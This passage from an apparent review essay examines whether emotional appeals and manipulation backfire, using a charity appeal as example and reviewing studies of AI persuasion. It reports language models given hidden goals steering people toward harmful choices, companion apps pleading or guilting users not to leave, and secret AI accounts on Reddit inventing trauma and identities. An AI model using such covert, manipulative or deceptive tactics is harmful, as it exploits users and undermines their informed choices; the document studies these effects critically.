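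These experiments show that a warning can cause resistance, but they are weaker evidence that suspicion does. Warnings that mentioned only the speaker's intent to persuade had nearly the same effect as warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.45 and −0.42). If people resisted because they suspected the speaker's motives, a warning about those motives should have caused more resistance. Wood and Quinn think that warnings lead people to strengthen their own arguments in advance. In support of this, warnings had no significant effect in three studies in which people were distracted before the message arrived.

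People who suspect an attempt at persuasion can even move toward the persuader's view. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after a warning but before the message, people moved toward the view they expected to hear (d = 0.37). Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree early to avoid feeling gullible if the message later persuades them. When researchers told people the message had been cancelled, the shift almost disappeared.

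An experiment by Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien tested criticism of a speaker separately from other ways of resisting. Participants heard a persuasive message and then copied out statements, supposedly to provide handwriting samples for research on lie detection. Those who copied statements expressing negative feelings, support for their own view or confidence in it resisted the message more than those who copied neutral statements, but those who copied criticisms of the speaker did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that thinking badly of a persuader is enough to make people resist, but participants may not have believed the criticisms they copied.

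#### Labels on sponsored content

Labels on sponsored content come closer to the choice between changed opinions and changed actions, because researchers have measured both attitudes and intentions. Eisend and colleagues report these average effects of adding a label:

| Outcome | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|
| Understanding that the content is meant to persuade | .26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical thoughts | .11 |
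| Credibility | −.13 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −.11 |
| Intention to buy the product or otherwise favour the brand | −.02 (not significant) |

Intentions hardly changed among 137,601 participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. The pattern fits the idea that suspicion affects opinions more than actions. But the attitude and intention results come from partly different studies, and perhaps few people in any study were about to buy the product.

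Eisend and colleagues also separated recognising an advertisement from understanding that it aims to persuade. In their statistical model, understanding this aim was linked with a worse opinion of the brand, while recognition was linked only with remembering the brand better. A donor may likewise see at once that Amina's letter is a fundraising appeal and not object until she thinks about why the charity chose that photograph.

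Labels also did more damage when they appeared after the content. Their average effect on attitudes toward the brand was −.35, compared with −.05 for other labels. Yet they improved people's understanding of the persuasive purpose about as much as labels shown earlier, so the extra damage must have another cause, perhaps annoyance at having already been taken in. If so, a charity that hides its purpose until the end of a story takes a greater risk than one that is open from the start.

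Together, the experiments make it likely that suspicion lowers people's opinion of a sender. There is less evidence that it reduces how much they give, and most of that evidence comes from Choi and Park.

### Costs that appear later

A donor who feels manipulated might give today but ignore the next letter, so an experiment that counts only immediate gifts could miss the effect. Suppose a charity writes to 10,000 donors every month and receives an average of $1.50 from each. A sad photograph in January leaves that month's average unchanged, but 200 more people than usual leave the mailing list. The charity then loses $300 a month, or $3,300 by the end of the year.

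Nobody knows how often this happens. Koutsoupia advises charities to consider using neutral expressions or positive outcomes to protect their long-term reputation. This is a sensible precaution, but Kang and colleagues' findings concern attitudes toward a campaign, and a donor can dislike one advertisement without losing trust in the charity.

Research on warnings also has little follow-up data. Only one of the papers Wood and Quinn could use measured attitudes two weeks later, so they left out those results. Peng and colleagues had only one guilt study that measured effects after more than a week.

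Small and Verrochi's participants did not avoid the children's charity after seeing a sad face. But they chose in the same session, and donors may tire of sad faces only after seeing them for a year.

Labels on sponsored content could also help the sender later. They make people more likely to recognise the brand, and people may remember the name after forgetting why they distrusted it. Eisend and colleagues found that labels did less harm to brand attitudes in more recent studies. People may be getting used to the labels, although the studies may have changed in other ways.

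### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether suspicion reduces giving, the charity would have to vary suspicion separately from the photograph. It could send its donors one of four letters, with either a sad or a neutral photograph of Amina and one of two notes underneath:

- "Our clinic photographs every child who arrives."
- "We chose this photograph because we hope it will move you to give."

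Both notes could be true of either photograph. The second draws attention to the tactic, although some readers may trust the charity more for admitting it. So the charity should check with a separate group that the second note makes people more suspicious. It should not ask the donors themselves, because asking about manipulation may make them suspect it.

If suspicion reduces giving, the sad photograph should raise more money than the neutral one with the first note, and that advantage should shrink or disappear with the second. If suspicion changes only opinions, the second note should make people think less of the charity, but the sad photograph's advantage should stay the same.

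The experiment would need about 12,500 donors to have an 80% chance of detecting a $0.20 change in the sad photograph's advantage, assuming individual gifts have a standard deviation of $2. The charity should then send all of them the same ordinary letters for a year and record who gives again, how much they give, and who leaves the mailing list.

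## Do emotional appeals written by AI persuade?

The charity could put a chatbot on its website to talk with visitors about Amina and ask for forty dollars. Like the letter, the chatbot could use her story, facts about malnutrition, or both. Large experiments leave little doubt that language models can change people's minds in conversation, but it is much less clear how much emotion contributes.

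Researchers usually study whether AI-written emotional appeals persuade by giving a model different instructions and comparing how much people's views change. The model writes new replies for every participant, so each instruction is tested through many different messages. This avoids a weakness of older experiments, which often compared a single story with a single set of facts. But researchers control only the instructions, so a model told to tell a story may also quote figures, and one told to give facts may choose heartbreaking ones.

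### Instructions to manipulate

In studies published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative cues. For others, they replaced that instruction with one not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining participants read six one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

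Everyone rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted people as switching sides if they started out opposed to the goal and crossed the midpoint. If they were neutral or already leaned towards the goal, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. The table shows the share of participants who changed in each way:

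| Topic and change | AI told to use cues | AI with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy, belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Investment, switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment, belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Supplement, switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Supplement, belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

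On public policy, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but had no detectable effect on beliefs, petitions or donations. With about 520 people in each group, the study can rule out only a large effect. The observed difference was 49% versus 46%, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of nearly 10.

Participants hardly seemed to notice whether the model had instructions to manipulate. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 4.24 when it did and 4.25 when it did not. They found it slightly less balanced when it had those instructions (3.50 against 3.70).

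The instructions did help with the other two subjects. They strengthened more beliefs about investments and did better on both measures for supplements. Emotion may explain this, but so may false claims, since only the model without these instructions was told not to deceive. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown which ones the model used in the others.

The supplement conversations were also unusually dull. Participants found the model repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 when it had just a hidden goal, compared with 3.32 when it was told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the text in its instructions. Telling it to manipulate may have helped simply by improving its conversation.

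The cards in the supplement study looked like customer reviews, with headings such as "Worked in 2 hours!", while the cards on policies gave general arguments and those on investments gave analysts' opinions. The reviews persuaded more people to switch sides than the other cards did, and the researchers think this may be because people found reviews more appealing. This is weak evidence that anecdotes persuade, since people may also change their minds more easily about supplements than about taxes.

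Results also differed between countries. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions or donate after discussing a policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A charity that tested its chatbot only on British visitors could misjudge how well it would work in India.

### Fear and guilt went with less persuasion

Only two of the eight cues in the study, appeals to fear and to guilt, name a particular feeling. The others include maligning a group, making false promises, creating false urgency, and casting doubt on what other people or the media report. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is therefore a better test of manipulation than of emotion. Akbulut and colleagues also define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate warning about measles would not count.

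In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act in line with the model's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or sowed doubt about outside information.

The researchers did not randomise these cues, so the correlations cannot show that the charity's chatbot would raise more money by avoiding guilt and attacking corrupt officials. Suppose one visitor tells the chatbot that she never gives to foreign charities, and another gives after two messages. The chatbot may try guilt on the first visitor because the facts have failed, but it has no reason to try it on the second. Guilt would then be correlated with fewer donations even if it made everyone who received it a little more generous.

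Some evidence suggests that the cues depend on the person. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with a cue more than doubled, to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without them. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. The positive correlations could arise similarly if people who already distrust the media both invite the model to agree with them and are easier to persuade.

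Some of the correlations may be due to chance, because the researchers compared several cues with four outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests. With six cues, for example, they would have made 24 comparisons and could expect about one to be statistically significant even if no cue had any effect. They present the analysis as exploratory.

The language model that counted the cues also made mistakes. It classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of difficult ones. Random mistakes would usually weaken a correlation, but a consistent mistake could create one, for instance if the model tended to label heated conversations as containing appeals to fear. The team also had to revise these results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data. The results are a good reason to run an experiment on fear and guilt, but they are too weak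 to base advice on.

A study of everyday advice also found little connection between manipulative tactics and persuasion. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk with GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing. Some versions had a hidden aim that could harm the user, while others had a benevolent hidden aim or none.

Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations using methods from earlier research for detecting manipulation, deception and persuasiveness. Eight of the nine scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, with correlations between −.05 and .04. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of .14. This analysis measured the size of a change but not its direction, so it would miss a tactic that moved people away from the model's view.

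### The case for information

If AI does not persuade through fear and guilt, the most likely alternative is that it persuades by immediately producing a relevant fact for almost any objection. The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The most advanced models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, were among the strongest available in May 2025.

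The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The most basic, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved people's agreement by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. An instruction to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points.

Telling the model to use stories worked less well than telling it to use facts. No instruction except the one to use facts beat the basic instruction by more than 1.37 points. The model did worse than with the basic instruction when it was told to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and talks about personal experiences. Kubin and colleagues cite a large study in which a similar combination of listening and stories changed people's views, so the method may work less well when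 a machine uses it.

The poor result for moral reframing casts some doubt on the view that a message should fit its audience, and so does the result for personalisation. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the person they were talking to, persuasion rose by an average of only 0.43 points. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues had found a much clearer benefit from matching messages to people's motives, but this was partly because mismatched messages did badly. A capable model may rarely write a badly mismatched message, which would leave less to gain from personalisation.

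To see why facts helped, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across the different instructions, the average correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was .76, but this estimate is very imprecise (95% interval .05 to .99). Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) in which AI models persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

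Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to provide facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Few people could check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat, so the model may have persuaded people partly by seeming knowledgeable.

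Researchers also cannot separate information from emotion by counting claims. Anyone can check the claim "Some children die of measles," and it may frighten a parent more than any adjective could. A model told to provide evidence may persuade people partly because some of its evidence is upsetting. To find out, researchers would need a model to make the same claims to everyone, in plain language to some and emotional language to others.

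#### What happens when the AI has to slow down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried to limit how much a model could write. They first compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models in the study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

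The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. In a second study, the researchers held some AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI then lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (estimated difference 0.0, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that AI wins by supplying more information. It shows that length or speed matters, but a 50-word reply contains fewer facts and also has less room for a story or a sympathetic remark.

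The coaching's small effect on persuasiveness is consistent with their explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims, but that was only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added about half a point, too little for the study to detect. Measured persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance.

Another experiment in the series is closer to the charity's problem because it involved real donations to Save the Children, which matter more to a charity than a change in opinion. AI was more than three times as effective at raising money as canvassers from a professional British fundraising firm. But the AI and the canvassers could have differed in speed, length, knowledge and tone, so the comparison does not show what made people give.

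### AI writers and human writers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (g = 0.02). Its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later experiments, in which AI was more persuasive than expert debaters, show that this average is out of date, at least for conversation.

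One older set of experiments in the meta-analysis compared health stories written by GPT-4 with stories written by people. Hölbling and colleagues list it among the studies in which AI did not do better than human communicators. Storytelling may therefore have been a relative weakness of earlier models, which would help explain why the instruction to tell stories worked less well than the instruction to provide facts.

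The meta-analysis also includes experiments by Bai and colleagues (2025), in which people read short messages about public policy written by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or people. The AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments and Simchon and colleagues (2024) as evidence that asking a model for emotional messages produces less persuasive ones than asking for logical messages.

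A warm tone may also please readers more than it persuades them. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) compares AI replies with successful human replies to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI replies came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. Nearly all of them expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title. The human replies seldom did, and more often shared knowledge or pointed out something in common.

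Raters who saw an AI reply alongside a successful human reply judged the AI reply more likely to change the original writer's mind 83% of the time. But the original writers never saw the AI replies, so the raters were guessing how someone else would react. Yin and colleagues' experiments with angry reviews showed how far people's judgments of a message can differ from its effect.

### Evidence that tactics and tone matter

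In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o was more persuasive when given a list of psychological tactics. The 233 participants imagined a decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to a quarrel with a friend, and rated one good option and three harmful ones. They then talked with one of three versions of the model and rated the options again.

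One version tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, and how many mentioned afterwards that the model seemed to have a motive of its own:

| Version of the model | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful response to a personal problem | Mentioned a motive (purchases) | Mentioned a motive (personal problems) |
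|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures (35.8% for the helpful version and 62.3% for the hidden aim), but the pattern is the same. The hidden aim did a lot of harm, and the list of tactics did not add to it.

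This is weaker evidence against emotional tactics than it looks. The version without the list was also given each participant's personality traits and instructions to reason about their emotions and vulnerabilities, so it could have appealed to their feelings without the list. The version with the list mostly used tactics meant to make people feel good. These appeared in 45.8% of its replies about personal problems, while tactics meant to make people feel guilty appeared in only 5.1%. Each version had about 39 participants for each type of decision, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

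The ratings of the options suggest that the tactics may have helped with some decisions but not others. For purchases, ratings shifted more towards the harmful option the model was promoting when it had the list of tactics (d = 0.68) than when it didn't (d = 0.48). For personal problems, they shifted less with the list (0.34) than without it (0.56).

At least with purchases, more people mentioned a hidden motive when the model had the list of tactics (about 11, against 5 without it), though this may be chance. If the difference is real, the tactics made people more likely to suspect a hidden motive but didn't protect them, which fits the evidence that suspicion changes opinions more readily than actions.

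Marusich and colleagues tested exaggerated language in another setting. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers call these explanations narratives, but they gave reasons in ordinary prose rather than telling stories.

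Marusich and colleagues found that people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, did not produce a reliable increase. But the neutral explanations did not do significantly better than the extreme ones, so the study does not show that plain information persuades better than exaggeration. The explanations did not make people more accurate, because people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

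#### Adapting to a person's body

The most interesting evidence about tone comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a very small study of 24 people. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer how the person felt and choose a suitable tone. In the other half, it received neither.

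People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the adaptive chatbot as more persuasive (3.75 against 2.33).

The amount of information does not easily explain this. The researchers told the chatbot to use no more than two sentences at a time in both conditions, its replies were about equally long, and the adaptive conversations were slightly shorter. How the chatbot made its case seems to have mattered.

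The adaptive chatbot's emotional tone may not be what made it more persuasive. It also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the other chatbot's, so it may have persuaded people by being more direct. The experiment also doesn't show that the model identified anyone's feelings correctly. Wei and colleagues could check this by giving it another person's measurements. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the wrong heart rate, its advantage would not come from understanding the person it was talking to.

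#### Chatbots that ask for donations

Wei and colleagues also summarise two experiments by Hüseyin Uğur Genç and colleagues that come closest to the charity's own decision, in which chatbots talked with people about giving to charity. The first, from 2025, varied the chatbot's emotional language, and the second, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), varied the personality its wording conveyed. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they decided to donate. If the charity makes its chatbot's language sadder, it should judge the effect by donations rather than by how moved visitors say they were.

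## How people respond when they know the emotion comes from a machine

Suppose the charity's chatbot writes to a visitor, "It breaks my heart that Amina was too weak to cry." The visitor knows that a language model wrote the sentence. She may find it fake, because she doubts that a machine feels anything about Amina, and wonder what else the charity has made up. Or she may be less guarded than she would be with a fundraiser, who earns a living by getting her money, because the machine seems to have nothing to gain.

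When a charity labels an emotional message as written by AI, the label should weaken the message if the feeling seems fake to people, but strengthen it if they lower their guard.

### Labels on arguments and on expressions of feeling

Labelling a policy argument as AI-generated barely changes how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96),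 which makes a drop of more than two points from the label unlikely. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

These messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a factual argument is credible whoever writes it, and they expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal and human.

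People read an apology partly as evidence about the person apologising. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes experiments with imagined messages that apologised or blamed someone. When a label said that the sender had used AI, people thought the message revealed less about the sender's moral character. A fact about malnutrition is equally true whoever writes it, but "we were in tears when Amina arrived" means less to a donor who learns that nobody at the clinic wrote it.

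*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reviews two earlier studies in which people rated comforting replies as less empathetic when a label attributed them to AI. In one of these studies, AI had written every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

Good writing can make up for a reply being labeled as AI. Wenger and colleagues asked people to imagine misfortunes, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and then to choose between reading a reply by a human and one by an AI, both accurately labeled. People chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time in the first three studies. But in the first study they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points in the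 third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose replies had earned high ratings for empathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a similar result, in which people felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both were accurately labeled.

Comforting replies aren't meant to change anyone's mind, so these studies show only that a label can make people like a message less. Charity appeals are closer to persuasion. *Effect of Disclosing AI-Generated Content on Prosocial Advertising Evaluation* (2024) found that people liked a charity advertisement less when they learned that AI had made it, apparently because it seemed less credible. Niu, Wang and colleagues measured donations in *AI helps until you say it does*. Fundraising letters by AI and by people raised giving by similar amounts, but the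 gain disappeared when the letter disclosed that AI was involved, even if a person had written it and AI had only edited it.

Labeling a message as machine-written changes neither liking nor belief when the message is a policy argument, but it lowers liking when the message expresses sympathy. For charity appeals, separate studies have found lower liking and lower giving. None of these experiments put the same label on an emotional and a factual version of one message, so something other than the emotion may explain the difference. For example, donors could think a charity cares less about its work if it lets software write to them. For the charity, the loss would be the mildest kind of backfire.

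The wording of the disclosure may also matter. In *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, people were more willing to pledge money when the creator's statement about using AI seemed authentic.

### Why people might lower their guard

The best evidence for the opposite expectation comes from experiments that the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes in *From People to Prompts* (2026). People discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both groups, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the person's view. People who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

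In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so arguing seemed pointless. People who don't argue have fewer objections in mind when they decide what to believe. This explanation differs slightly from the idea that a machine seems to have no motive. It fits the research on warnings, in which people resisted a message by preparing arguments against it.

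In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot. A prominent AI label made no difference to support for the policy, which rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. The label also did not change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation. But at least 98% of the people who saw no label also said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. Because almost everyone believed they were talking to a machine, the result does not contradict Tomaino's experiment, which compared people who believed this with people who believed they faced a human.

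Boissin and colleagues (2025), cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking with an AI or a human. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people lower their guard with a machine. People who believe a conspiracy theory may argue for it whoever is listening, while few people care enough about exercising in the morning to argue with a machine. If so, the lowered guard matters most for opinions that people hold lightly.

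Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes fundraising experiments that involved more emotion than Tomaino's example or the policy conversations. The appeal told one individual's story. People were less suspicious when an AI told the story in the first person than when a human did. The researcher, Thomas Talhelm, suggests that people see a human who asks for money as biased and an AI as more objective. The first of his three studies divided 345 participants among four versions of the appeal, or fewer than 90 per version.

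Talhelm's findings are hard to reconcile with the donations that Niu and colleagues measured. The two may differ in who seems to be speaking. A donor who learns that AI wrote the charity's letter may feel that the staff were pretending to speak for themselves, while an AI that openly narrates a story is not speaking in anyone's place. To test this, the charity could have its chatbot introduce itself as an AI and tell Amina's story to some visitors, and send others the same words in a letter from the director with a note that AI wrote it.

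### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, so their users always know that the emotion comes from a machine. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. Across three collections of real chatbot conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

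The researchers then tested six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes. At five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of these replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none. Among the manipulative replies, about 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 16% hinted that the user would miss something.

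De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the goodbye and one of the replies, imagined using the app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it and to speak badly of it.

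| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral reply | 16 seconds | 46 | 35 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 43 | 36 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 | 39 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 60 | 52 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 | 62 |
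| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 | 67 |

The plea "I need you" kept people in the conversation more than twice as long as a neutral reply did, but it also made them much more inclined to abandon the app.

The plea did not seem to work by making people feel guilty. In the mediation analysis, guilt explained none of the extra time or messages, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a companion after 15 minutes. Enjoyment did not explain them either. Angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words, but they did not stay longer. Some evidently stayed just long enough to object. One replied to the companion that grabbed their arm, "Are you threatening me?" Anger thus briefly raised the engagement that the app was designed to get, whereas in ordinary accounts of reactance it drives people away.

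Many others stayed to be polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing and found that 42.8% answered courteously and 75.4% repeated that they wanted to go. People still seem to feel they should not leave in the middle of a conversation, even when they know they are talking to software.

The hint about "one more thing" instead made people curious, and everyone in that group whose conversation the researchers read wanted to know what the companion had to say. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or criticise it. This counts against the idea that people resist a tactic once they notice it, unless they thought this one was fair or harmless.

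Two features of the experiments could exaggerate the contrast. In the first experiment, the neutral reply closed the conversation with a friendly goodbye, whereas most of the others called for an answer, so some of the extra time may be the time it takes to answer any message. In the second, the neutral reply was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off the app and hidden a small negative effect of the hint. The intentions also concern an imaginary app, and a lonely user who has talked with the same companion for a year might feel more guilt at its plea and find it harder to leave.

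### Invented lives on Reddit

Companion apps are open about being machines, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit debating forum r/changemyview. Some of the accounts told personal stories, and readers had no reason to doubt that a real person had lived them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one account posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

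Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments, which Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. For some comments, the Zurich team had used other models to infer a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model picked the one to publish.

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify the comments. About 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which the accounts must have invented. But 75% also cited outside sources such as laws or research, and only 20% used emotion in place of reasoning, so the invented experiences mostly accompanied arguments. People who post on the forum award a mark called a delta to comments that change their minds, and the accounts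 reportedly received between 6 and 12 each. The released comments do not show which instructions or model produced them, so nobody can say how many of those deltas were due to the stories.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users and moderators objected to the deception, the false identities and the profiling of people who had not agreed to take part. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action and that the university would not publish the results. The principal investigator later received a formal warning. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

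This episode is the clearest case of people learning only afterwards that a moving story came from a machine, and they were angry. Their anger can't be attributed to the machine alone, since a human who invented a rape to win an argument would also have caused outrage. No one asked the people who had awarded deltas whether they changed their minds back. The research on angry reviews suggests that some would not have, because people can think badly of a message and still follow it.

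### Warnings that name the tactic or the aim

People usually know when they are talking with a machine, so a warning has to tell them something more useful. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people describe a real quarrel they had had to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the person had done as justified. Some participants saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings added that such agreement harms relationships.

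The warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattery may work through those feelings, which a warning about accuracy does not change.

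The result is less conclusive than the paper's title implies. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worthwhile. The confidence intervals for how warnings about flattery affected people's belief that they were in the right include a reduction of about 0.2, so the warnings may still have a modest benefit.

A more specific disclosure made the chatbot much less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the policy it would argue for, how it would try to persuade people, and that it was to hide this goal. This group's support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more, and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

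People who received the disclosure did not become significantly angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. The disclosure therefore seems to have worked through people's knowledge of persuasion rather than through reactance, although the researchers measured these reactions only after people had given their final opinion. The result is some of the best evidence that making people suspicious can change what they believe as well as how they rate a message. However, a source with orders to hide its goal is a less reliable source of facts, so people had a sensible reason to discount its claims. The chatbot argued mainly from evidence, and nobody has shown that the same disclosure would protect people from a sad story.

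#### Flagging tactics during the conversation

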